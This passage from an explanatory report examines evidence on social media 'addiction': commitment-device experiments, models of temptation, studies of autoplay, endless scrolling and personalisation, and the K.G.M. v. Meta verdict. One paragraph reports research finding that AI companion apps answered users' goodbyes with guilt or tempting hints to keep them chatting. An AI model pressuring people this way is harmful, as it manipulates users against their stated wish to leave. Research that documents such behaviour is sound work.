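The main worry about the addiction label is that it treats ordinary behaviour as an illness. Levounis writes in Psychiatric News' *Be Prepared to Address Technological Addictions in Psychiatric Practice* that most people can use technology for long periods without ill effect. Meshi warns that wrongly diagnosed people could face stigma and take medication they don't need. The word may do some harm even without a diagnosis. In an experiment with 824 Instagram users, Anderson and Wood found that those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The experiment measured feelings, though, and does not show that anyone went on to use Instagram more.

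Supporters of a diagnosis reasonably reply that formal criteria would give doctors and researchers a common standard, an argument Meshi also sets out. Criteria that required lasting impairment would exclude the retired teacher and probably Hanna, whereas a loose cut-off on a questionnaire might include them both. A diagnosis could therefore reduce overuse of the word, provided the public paid attention to the criteria.

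Part of the dispute is about whether addiction requires a particular mechanism. Satel, who is sceptical of the label, argues that clinicians define addiction by how people behave, regardless of their dopamine activity. If so, the TikTok experiments cannot show that nobody is addicted, because someone could repeatedly lose jobs because of TikTok and still score normally on every test of wanting. Gunschera and colleagues, who are more concerned with treatment, argue that if the mechanism differs from that of drug addiction, drug addiction treatments such as abstinence may not work. Satel's definition seems better for deciding who needs help, while research on mechanisms seems better for choosing the treatment.

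Meshi wants trained experts to settle the matter with data, rather than juries like the one in California that had just found Meta and Google liable. Meshi suggests that governments could require companies to give researchers secure access to records of what users do. Those records, like the timestamps of posts, would not show what users had intended, so researchers would still have to ask them.

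## How much of their use people would rather avoid

Researchers can learn what people intend by letting them restrict their own future behaviour. If Hanna sets a thirty-minute limit on her video app at breakfast for that night, she presumably expects that without the limit she would watch for longer than she thinks she should. Economists call such a restriction a commitment device, and they have used demand for these devices to estimate how much of their social media use people would rather avoid.

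### What economists mean by addiction

Economists describe addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today raises demand for it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people consume more now than they would have chosen in advance. Cigarettes are the standard example. Smoking makes people want more cigarettes, and smokers who plan to quit often smoke anyway.

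Habit formation alone need not harm anyone. The more the retired teacher takes part in her Welsh group, the more people she knows there and the more she wants to come back. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory in which people foresee this effect and sensibly choose to start anyway. Economists also use "habit formation" more loosely than psychologists do, so the term can apply to the teacher even if she doesn't log in automatically or wouldn't carry on once the group became dull.

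The two cause trouble when they combine. If Hanna stays up watching videos later than she meant to on Monday, she wants them slightly more on Tuesday, which makes it harder to stop as early as she would like. Still, someone who overuses an app by ten minutes a day could meet this definition, and no doctor would treat that.

### A model of a tempting app

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, turned the definition into equations. Their model divides time into three-week periods, and past use builds up a stock that partly fades in each one:

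next s = ρ × (s + x)

Here x is the person's use in hours a day, s is the stock from earlier periods, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of both that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 0.3, an extra hour a day for one three-week period adds 0.3 to the stock in the next period and 0.09 in the one after.

In the simplest version of the model, the stock then affects how much the person uses:

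x = A + λs + (γ − p)/k

A is the person's underlying taste for the apps, and λ is the effect of the stock. The price p is normally zero, and k is the hourly charge that would cut use by an hour a day. Temptation, γ, works like a subsidy. If γ is $1, Hanna behaves at night as if someone were paying her a dollar an hour to watch, though at breakfast she would have chosen as if γ were zero.

Hanna may be only partly aware of this. If she foresees all the temptation she will feel, she can predict her use correctly and may want a limit, but if she foresees none of it, she sees no need for one and is surprised every night by how much she uses. Most people are probably somewhere in between. In the model, people can also know that today's use increases tomorrow's and still ignore this when they decide what to do.

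### Paying people and letting them set limits

Allcott and colleagues tested the model between March and July 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, or 39% less. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Cutting back had in some way reduced people's desire for the apps, at least for a while.

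To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some participants could extend a limit as soon as they reached it, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it. Access to these limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% at some point set one tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks.

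People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. About 58% would give up something, and 20% would give up more than $10. Only about one participant in 500 received what they chose, so some may have answered carelessly. But those who valued the limits more also tended to set tighter ones and report more signs of addiction, which suggests that the answers at least partly reflected how much people wanted the limits.

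Participants predicted their own use fairly accurately. Those given neither payments nor limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average and offered money for accuracy. Using their model, the researchers estimated that people foresaw about three-quarters of the temptation they would feel.

Participants also predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last, but they hardly acted on this. The researchers had announced the payments three weeks ahead, and anyone who cut back early would have found it easier to earn the money later. According to the model, people who took full account of habit formation would have cut their use of the apps by about 16 minutes a day while they waited. In the second half of the wait, participants cut it by about 2 minutes a day.

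### From 22 minutes to 48

Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is about twice the effect they observed. The estimate is larger because it includes habit formation. People who resist temptation for long enough should also come to want the apps less.

The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and uses the drop of 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. Payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so k is about $2.68 and temptation is worth 24.3/60 × 2.68, or $1.09 an hour. In the model, the payments should reduce use by λρ × 55.9 minutes in the first period after they end, and by λ(ρ × 19.2 + ρ² × 55.9) in the second. The observed reductions were 19.2 and 12.3 minutes, which give a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15.

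Now suppose that Hanna uses the apps for one minute a day less and keeps this up. Her stock eventually falls by 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on, or about 0.43 minutes. Multiplied by 1.15, this reduces the use she wants by another 0.49 minutes. That further reduction lowers the stock again, and the effects add up:

24.3 + 11.9 + 5.8 + 2.9 + … = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

So about half of the 48 minutes is a projection. With these values of ρ and λ, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes to roughly 33, 38 and 41 over the next three periods. In the experiment, it instead shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week.

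Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If the second explanation is right, the doubling may not apply to limits. The 16% estimate is therefore better supported than the 31% estimate.

The true figure could still be higher than 16%, because the limits did not hold people to their plans. The limits participants set would have cut their original use by 53 minutes a day across all their apps, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people extended their limits when they reached them. Most of the 19 alternative calculations the researchers tried also produced estimates above 31%. But those calculations use the same basic model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

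Individuals also vary widely around the average of 48 minutes. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They inferred this spread from how tightly people set their limits, so it is less certain than the average. It fits what participants said at the outset, when 42% thought they used their phones the right amount and 23% were moderately or very interested in setting limits.

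### How far the estimate can stretch

The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements shown to about 3.3 million Facebook and Instagram users, fewer than 1% of whom clicked. The advertisements did not mention phones or social media, which made it less likely that people joined because they wanted to cut down. The researchers turned away the roughly 5% who already used an app to limit their phone use, and who may have had the strongest wish for limits. Adjusting the sample to resemble American adults in age, education and other basic characteristics raised the estimate, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

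The study also took place early in the pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. Participants gave similar answers when asked how they had felt about their use in 2019, and the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic changed. Their memories of 2019 may not be reliable, but the pandemic alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

The way people set limits probably matters more. Allcott and colleagues used surveys to guide participants through the process, ask how much they would ideally use each app and encourage them to set limits to match. They expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. This is a serious problem for using the study to predict what a new phone setting would do, but it matters less for estimating how much use people would rather avoid, unless the questions persuaded people that they ought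 to cut down.

The model also assumes linear demand, meaning that each extra dollar an hour removes the same number of minutes, but the experiment tested only one price. If a payment of 50 cents an hour would have removed most of those 56 minutes, the temptation people felt would be worth much less than $1.09 an hour.

It is also unclear how much time the limits freed. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, and participants reported using the six apps for about 4 more minutes on other devices. If Hanna swaps Instagram for a puzzle game she likes no better, she keeps to her limit but gains little. The payments caused no detectable shift to other phone apps, and the researchers do not know why the limits and payments differed in this way.

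The earlier choice may not always deserve priority. The model treats what Hanna wants at breakfast as her real preference and what she wants at midnight as temptation. That seems right if she regrets the late night afterwards, as she usually does. But she may have had an awful day that she could not foresee at breakfast, and a funny video may be just what she needs. Extending a limit was surely a lapse for participants in some cases, but it was probably a good decision in others.

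People's later answers suggest that they welcomed at least part of the reduction. Both the payments and the limits lowered their scores on a questionnaire about phone addiction and brought their use closer to what they called ideal. The payments raised well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits had no statistically clear effect on well-being.

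Even taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the temptation is mild on average. A charge of $1.09 an hour would bring use down to what people would have chosen in advance. This supports a weak form of the compulsion premise, that many people use the apps somewhat more than they mean to, but gives much less support to the idea that the typical user cannot stop.

### Why people can overuse something that benefits them

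In their brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that this overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks. The loss rises from almost nothing for the first unwanted minute to a rate of about $1.09 an hour for the last, so the average is half that rate. For 24.3 minutes of overuse a day, the loss is about 22 cents. The total for all 254 million American social media users is about $20.3 billion a year.

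The brief compares this with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The estimates range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in the United States for a single platform.

Both can be true because the loss comes from the last minutes of use and most of the benefit from the earlier ones. Suppose that Hanna's first half-hour a day, when she hears from friends, is worth $3 more to her than anything else she could do with the time. The second half-hour is worth $1 more, and the third is worth 30 cents less. She is $3.70 a day better off than she would be without the app, and that gain would be $4 if she stopped after an hour. So a large surplus does not rule out overuse, and people who overuse an app may still be better off with it.

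The totals are only roughly comparable. The loss estimate covers six apps, including a web browser, and leaves out any long-run effect of past use on how people feel. It also assumes that everyone overuses the apps by the average amount. In this model, doubling someone's overuse quadruples their loss, so the total is too low if overuse is concentrated in a minority. For some of the top 13%, the losses could well exceed the benefits. The surplus estimates also have problems, since part of a platform's value to Hanna is that her friends are already on it.

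### Short videos

Allcott and colleagues list among their limitations that the six apps in the 2020 experiment did not include TikTok, and that short video has grown enormously since. The most direct evidence on short video comes from *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025), which studied a paid American app where viewers use tokens to unlock a drama of 80 one-minute episodes. A $4.99 package covers about 8 episodes and a $29.99 package covers all of them, so someone who plans to finish the series saves money by buying the large one.

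Many people instead bought small packages again and again. Bao treats the choice of package as a sign of what they planned, and estimates that paying viewers meant to watch for 28 minutes on average but watched for 51, or 82% more. They also spent $5.51 more than they needed to.

Bao attributes this to temptation lasting longer than a single video. Suppose that watching is worth 5 cents a minute less to Hanna than going to bed, but the next six minutes of watching always seem worth 15 cents a minute more than they are. A one-minute clip then seems worth 10 cents more than going to bed, so she watches it and faces the same choice again. A thirty-minute programme seems worth 60 cents less, (30 × −5) + (6 × 15), so she goes to bed. This could explain why someone watches an hour of clips after turning down an hour-long film.

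Viewers may instead have bought small packages because they were still finding out whether they liked the series. Bao (2026), in slides also titled *Just One More Clip*, tested this by calculating whether viewers would have saved money by replacing their first $4.99 package in each part of the series with a $9.99 one. Between episodes 10 and 40, they would have lost money on average, so buying small made sense. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they presumably knew what they thought of the series, they would have saved money. But the later group contains only 254 cases, compared with 1,140 in the earlier one. Some viewers probably did have a self-control problem, but 82% looks too high if many of the early buyers were just being careful.

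Bao's estimate of how long temptation lasts has also risen between versions, from 4.7 minutes in the April 2025 draft to 6.6 minutes that September and 11.2 minutes in the version that Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes. The behaviour Bao observed was the same in each version, so the differences must come largely from the modelling.

Bao applies the model to TikTok and reaches a much bleaker result than Allcott and colleagues. In the September 2025 version, Bao estimates that self-control problems cost American users $10.2 billion a month and that the remaining benefit is only $1.1 billion. The estimate is based on how people responded to a drama they paid to watch, with a plot that made them want the next episode, whereas TikTok is a free feed of unrelated clips. Bao's slides present the calculation as a "fun exercise", and it is best to treat it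 as one.

Evidence that short video is habit-forming is mixed. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found patterns in platform records that resembled those of substance abuse, though such records do not show what people intended. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which people who had been paid to stay off the app for four weeks showed no significant change in use afterwards. If habits formed as they did in the American experiment, these people should have used the app less after the break.

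### Whether limits and delays work

In their initial survey, Allcott and colleagues found that only about 5% of people already used an app to limit their phone use, which is puzzling if people want help with self-control. Some may not know that such tools exist, and others may have found them too easy to ignore. Most of the limits built into phones let the user override them immediately. But if users can't override a limit, they may abandon it the first time they have a good reason to stay on.

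A short delay is a possible compromise. If Hanna has to wait two minutes before extending her limit, she is deciding about a slightly later moment, when the temptation may have faded. Allcott and colleagues are now comparing the different delays in their original experiment to see which works best.

In an experiment by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 269 people aged 13 to 17 used their phones normally for two weeks. After that, whenever they opened a social media app, they had to reflect on their use, plan how long they would stay or wait briefly. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports that planning cut daily use by 33.8% and waiting cut it by 38.0%, while reflection alone made no significant difference. The teenagers often gave up before the app had opened. The authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports that they did not feel they were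 missing out.

These results show that a small obstacle can prevent a lot of use, but not that all of that use was unwanted, since obstacles can also deter people from things they want to do. The teenagers did not choose their obstacle, unlike the adults in the American experiment, who chose their own limits, so the Danish percentages are not estimates of self-control problems. The percentages also compare each group with its own earlier use, so part of the fall could have had other causes, though the lack of change in the reflection group makes that less likely.

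Limits can also fail. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people divided their time between browsing Pinterest and doing paid transcription. Time limits generally made no difference or led people to browse for longer, yet 51% of participants in one experiment thought the limits were working. Perhaps people treated the limit as an allowance to use up. The tasks were brief, so the experiments provide little evidence about a limit that closes an app every night for twelve weeks.

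Tools that reduce use can have mixed results. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026), a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, an app that let people choose their own restrictions cut time on their most troublesome app by about 29 minutes a day but did not significantly reduce problematic social media use. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) studied an app that rewarded university students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it attended more classes and concentrated better, but they spent less time studying outside class and their grades did not clearly improve.

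No one has yet produced an estimate like the 31% for people under 18. The main effects in the 2020 experiment were similar among participants under 30, but it included no children. Allcott and colleagues suspect that self-control problems may be greater in adolescence. They also note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, which makes it harder to measure how far their use exceeds what they would have chosen in advance. A trial in Illinois schools, registered as *Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use*, is now offering students payments and commitment devices and will run until August 2027. It will measure both whether students want the devices and whether they use social media less.

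## Whether autoplay, endless scrolling and personalisation prolong use

A time limit restricts Hanna without changing the app. Researchers can also switch off one of the app's features to see whether people leave sooner. They have tried this with autoplay, endless scrolling and personalisation, which critics often blame for long sessions.

Endless scrolling has no stopping point like the last page of a newspaper, where a reader has to find something else to do. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer having to choose it. Personalisation selects videos that suit the viewer better, which gives them less reason to leave.

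Autoplay, endless scrolling and personalisation could each lengthen a session by the same amount. Suppose Hanna considers stopping after every video and stops one time in twenty. She will watch 20 videos on average. If the app's design makes her consider stopping only after every second video, she will watch 40 on average. She will also average 40 if she still considers stopping after every video, but the videos are so much better that she stops only one time in forty.

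### Autoplay

On Netflix, the next episode normally starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 American viewers who watched at least three times a week and had never disabled autoplay. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to turn it off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants later requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers.

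People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than those with it, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. Those are large differences, since participants had previously watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. The gap between videos grew by only 24 seconds, so people were stopping sooner rather than just watching the same amount more slowly.

The figure of 21 minutes is easy to misread because both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part put Netflix on their minds, and the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The result for sessions is firmer, because sessions stayed about the same length in one group and got shorter in the other. But the researchers counted a new session after any break of ten minutes or more, so someone who spent twelve minutes washing up between episodes would have been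 recorded as having two short sessions instead of one long one.

Netflix's records also don't show whether anyone was watching. Some participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. With autoplay on, episodes keep playing after a viewer falls asleep, so part of the reduction may come from episodes that would have played with nobody watching. With only 38 people in each group, the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than the one measured.

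The experiment also removed two things at once, because the end of an episode is both a stopping point and a moment when the viewer has to choose. One participant noticed, when picking up the remote for the third time, that this was the third episode. That person may have stopped sooner because of the effort or because the interruption helped them keep count.

Autoplay works differently on TikTok, where a video starts by itself but the user has to swipe to get the next one. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) asked 20 people aged 21 to 28 to browse their own TikTok feeds on a tablet in a laboratory. Each person tried four versions: the ordinary feed, one that paused after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to load more, one that played each video only after a tap, and one with both changes. After 4 to 12 minutes with each version, they answered eleven questions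 about how much control they felt.

Having to tap raised the average score from 4.56 to 5.25, about 0.7 standard deviations. The pause raised it only to 4.75, which could easily be chance. Participants also overestimated how long they had been watching, by an average of four and a half minutes with the ordinary feed and just over three minutes when they had to tap. This is the opposite of how Schüll's gamblers lost track of time, though time may drag for people in a laboratory.

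These results are weak evidence on whether autoplay prolongs use, because the researchers decided when each session ended. Participants could also tell which version they were using. People who have to start every video by hand will probably report more control, even if they are no better able to stop. Participants preferred the version with the pause to the one with the tap. One explained that the point of opening TikTok was to be carried along.

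### Endless scrolling

The evidence on stopping points is thinner. Critics often say that endless scrolling puts people into a daze in which they take in very little. In *Design Frictions on Social Media*, Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) tested this with 30 people, who used an endless feed and a version that made them react to each post before they could see more. They recognised more posts afterwards when they had to react, but most of them found that version frustrating. The improvement in memory fits the idea of a daze, but reacting to each post would probably improve memory anyway. It also doesn't show that people would have left sooner.

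Another approach is to interrupt people while they scroll. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) write in *Scrolling in the Deep* that such interruptions have had some initial success, but that users become desensitised because the prompts don't take account of what they are doing. They followed 72 people for seven days to see how users' situations affect their response to interruptions. If people do get used to interruptions, a short trial will overstate how well they work.

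A prompt is also a weak substitute for a feed that ends, because the user can dismiss it and carry on. None of these three experiments tested a feed that ended. A platform could do so by limiting some consenting users to sixty videos a night, though it would have to check whether they switched to another app after reaching the limit.

### Personalisation

The evidence on personalisation is much stronger, mainly because one company switched it off for two million people. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Kalra chose the two million at random to receive random posts, while six million others kept their usual feed. Nobody had to volunteer, so the results don't depend on what sort of person signs up for research.

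Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35%, or around five minutes a day among a group of active Hindi-language users. The number of posts people viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212. If both figures describe the same users, they also spent about a quarter less time on each post.

But 35% probably overstates what personalisation adds to a decent general feed, because good videos picked by an editor for everybody would probably hold people's attention better than a random feed. The fall in time on one platform may also overstate the fall in total use. Viewing fell most among people who had previously seen the most abusive posts, and they reported spending more time on other platforms.

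In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the standard feed to a chronological one, which put the newest posts first, during the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms.

That experiment changed more than how closely posts were personalised. The chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy material on both platforms, and users might leave because of the politics. A chronological feed can also restore something like a stopping point, since users who reach a post from this morning know they have caught up. It is also still partly personalised, because what people see depends on their social networks, as Kalra points out.

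The experiments on TikTok are more useful for the question of control. In *For you vs. for everyone*, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) followed 88 users through a week with the normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week, participants opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less, and their self-regulation improved. The researchers took the usage figures from screenshots rather than relying on participants' memory. But everyone had the normal feed first and there was no separate control group, so the daily surveys about TikTok may have led people to cut down. The Netflix users watched more while researchers were studying them, which suggests that taking part in a study can change how much people watch.

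Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, avoided this problem by including a control group. Their two-week experiment involved 612 people in the European Union, where TikTok users can turn personalisation off. The app then shows popular videos from the user's area and around the world, according to Social Media Today. One group turned personalisation off and the other used TikTok as normal (SIPS, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2025, a conference summary). Turning it off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. However, participants knew which group they were in, and those who had changed the setting may have expected to feel more in control.

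The four-week experiment on Douyin suggests that turning off personalisation can reduce use even after the four weeks are over. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* describes one group paid to stay off the app and another paid to turn off personalisation. Afterwards, the second group used Douyin less than the control group did. Its members also said that they worked or studied more efficiently, and they thought worse of the app. The group that had stayed off Douyin showed no significant change in use, so a month without personalisation seems to have reduced later use more than a month without the app.

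One possible reason is that the recommender had lost touch with people's tastes, so the feed was still worse when personalisation came back. But it should also have lost touch with the tastes of people who had not used the app at all. Perhaps a month of dull videos changed what people expected from Douyin in a way that a month without it did not. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, planned to ask about the first explanation in a similar experiment due to start in December 2024. That experiment would not isolate personalisation perfectly either, because participants were to log out and browse as guests, which probably also cuts them off from their messages and the accounts they follow.

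### Whether people can judge the effect on themselves

Most people don't think these features affect them much. Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra (2025), in *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction*, surveyed 3,252 people in Germany about social networks, video services or online shops. Respondents who said their services had a given feature then rated whether it made them use those services more or less. For most combinations of feature and service, a majority reported no effect. Reports of increased use were most common for social networks, where 40% thought endless scrolling lengthened their use and 41% thought personalised content did.

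This may conflict with the experiments less than it seems to. If a feature adds 50 minutes a day for 40% of users and nothing for the rest, it adds 20 minutes on average, yet most people are right to say that it doesn't prolong their use.

Some people are probably wrong about how personalisation affects them, though. To judge its effect, Hanna would have to know how long she would watch an unpersonalised feed, which she has never seen. Many people don't notice personalisation. Only a little over half of the respondents asked about social networks said theirs showed personalised content, though the largest services do so by default. The others were not asked how personalisation affected them.

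Participants in the American experiment on time limits predicted their own app use quite accurately, but they could have done so without knowing why they used the apps that much. In the same way, someone can predict an electricity bill without knowing how much of it comes from the fridge.

Before the study, 95% of the Netflix participants agreed that they controlled how long they spent watching, and 84% thought that they watched a reasonable amount. They may have been right despite the shorter sessions without autoplay, since a person can be in control and still watch another episode because it is easy to. If autoplay was adding a quarter of an hour to their sessions, few of them seem to have considered that a problem.

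People can also blame features too readily. Harpenau and colleagues found that respondents who reported stronger effects of these features scored higher on addiction questionnaires. The features may affect these people more, or people who are unhappy with how much they scroll may blame the app's design because it is an obvious target.

### Whether longer use shows compulsion

Personalisation almost certainly makes people use feeds for longer, and autoplay probably does too. Longer use isn't enough to show compulsion, because people also spend more time on better products, just as they stay up later reading a good novel than a bad one. Kalra interprets the fall in use in India as evidence that people value personalisation, but a critic could interpret it as a measure of how compulsive the feed is.

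Measuring enjoyment is one way to compare these readings. If personalisation simply gives people better videos, they should enjoy the app less without it and want it back. If it only keeps them watching longer than they would like, they should lose little by turning it off and be glad they did.

Dekker and colleagues found that enjoyment fell, so personalisation was giving people something they liked. The improvement in self-regulation is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because dull things are easy to put down. Someone who swaps a thriller for a dull book will find it easier to stop at bedtime, even if they were never compulsive about thrillers. The fall in problematic use that Masciantonio and Gugushvili found is better evidence for the critics. People wouldn't report symptoms such as failed attempts to cut down merely because they liked an app.

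Autoplay differs slightly because it doesn't change the episodes, so better content cannot explain the longer sessions. But viewers also value convenience. About half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and some of them said they didn't want to leave a comfortable position to find the remote. About a third planned to keep it off. At least some of that third probably didn't want the extra viewing, while the others may have been happy with it or just preferred what they were used to.

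Both readings can also be true of the same person. Suppose Hanna plans to watch a general feed for 20 minutes and watches for 25, but plans to watch a personalised one for 30 and watches for 50. Personalisation then adds 25 minutes to her viewing, of which she intended 10. If she enjoyed the feed less after turning personalisation off, that would show she had lost something, but not how many of the extra minutes she had intended. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people's intended and actual viewing times under each kind of feed.

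Users of AI companion apps, which offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner, sometimes signal that they mean to stop by saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six of these apps. Five of the apps replied with guilt, a tempting hint or some other pressure to stay 37% of the time, and the sixth, a wellness app, never did. They then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye to it. On average, people stayed for another 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell and 98 seconds after the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, seemed to explain the difference. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. These replies come closer to holding people against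 their stated intention than anything in the experiments on feeds. But the participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so it is unclear how many wanted to go, and 82 extra seconds is a short delay. The method would also be hard to apply to feeds, because people don't tell a feed when they mean to leave.

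## What courts and regulators have found about addictive design

Experiments on autoplay and personalisation estimate a feature's average effect on a group of people, while a court hearing a claim for damages has to decide whether a company behaved reasonably and how its behaviour affected one person.

Whether a feature harms users in general and whether it harmed the person suing can have different answers. Suppose that 10% of teenagers who use a plain version of an app become depressed, compared with 12% of those who use a version with endless scrolling. A large enough experiment would show that endless scrolling causes depression. But if one depressed teenager who used the endless-scrolling version sued, the feature would probably not be to blame, because about 10 of every 12 such teenagers would have become depressed anyway. Conversely, a survey of two thousand people would probably miss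 the harm from a feature that severely harms one user in ten thousand, yet that user could have a strong case.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

The best-known case ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M., sued Meta over Instagram and Google over YouTube. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial.

She claimed that the companies were negligent, meaning that they had not taken reasonable care in designing or running their services. She also claimed failure to warn, meaning that they knew or should have known of a danger that users would not notice for themselves, and did not warn them.

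Jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta and all seven about YouTube on the *Verdict Form* (2026) of the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles. One question was whether the company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the plaintiff's harm, and another was whether its failure to warn was. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

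None of the questions the jurors answered mentions addiction. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026) overstates the verdict when it opens by saying the jury found the platforms addictive and harmful to children. The closest the jurors came to a general finding was that each company knew, or should have known, that its platform's design or operation was dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors. They did not have to decide how many minors were affected or how badly.

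K.G.M. said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had spent up to 16 hours on Instagram in one day. Her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. She argued that the platforms' design contributed to her anxiety, depression, distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts.

Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, also relied on the companies' internal documents. An Instagram employee had written that staff there were "basically pushers", and a YouTube memo reportedly described "viewer addiction" as a goal. If the quotations are fair, they are good evidence of what some employees believed or wanted. Like Sean Parker's remarks about dopamine, they are weaker evidence about users, because they include no measurements.

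Lanier also cited Project Myst, an internal Meta study. He said it found that children who had been through "adverse effects" were the most likely to become addicted to Instagram, and that parents could not stop it.

Meta replied that K.G.M. had faced serious difficulties before she used social media, and that Instagram may have been a healthy outlet when things were bad at home. Its lawyers argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems (Janjevic, 2026, *Meta, YouTube found liable in US social media addiction case*). YouTube's lawyer said that her medical records contained no mention of an addiction to YouTube.

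Meta's argument about her family and Lanier's argument from Project Myst could both be right. If unhappy children are more likely to lose control of their use, a troubled home could have made K.G.M. ill and also made Instagram more dangerous for her. But unhappy children might spend longer online and be just as ill if they didn't. The jurors had to decide which explanation fit K.G.M., with no way to find out how her childhood would have gone without Instagram.

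The companies also argued that no warning would have changed what K.G.M. did, and that she kept watching because of the content, not the "scroll mechanism" (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The Netflix experiment is some evidence against the second argument, since sessions were about 17 minutes shorter without autoplay even though the same programmes were available, but an effect of that size is far too small to explain a 16-hour day.

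The jury deliberated for nearly nine days. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and nine agreed on the damages and how to divide them, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta YouTube negligence verdict*. Nine votes are enough for a verdict in a California civil case. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and made Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%.

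The *Verdict Form* for damages required the jurors to divide all the responsibility between the two companies and had no line for her family or anything else, so the 70% does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness. On the same form, the jurors found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". This finding required clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than for the rest of the verdict, and allowed another $3 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $6 million.

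Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They are likely to rely on Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kuhl had told the jurors to treat the way a platform delivers content as separate from the content itself, and a higher court may distinguish the two differently. The companies are also expected to argue that the evidence did not show that design features were a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injuries, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

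### The other American cases

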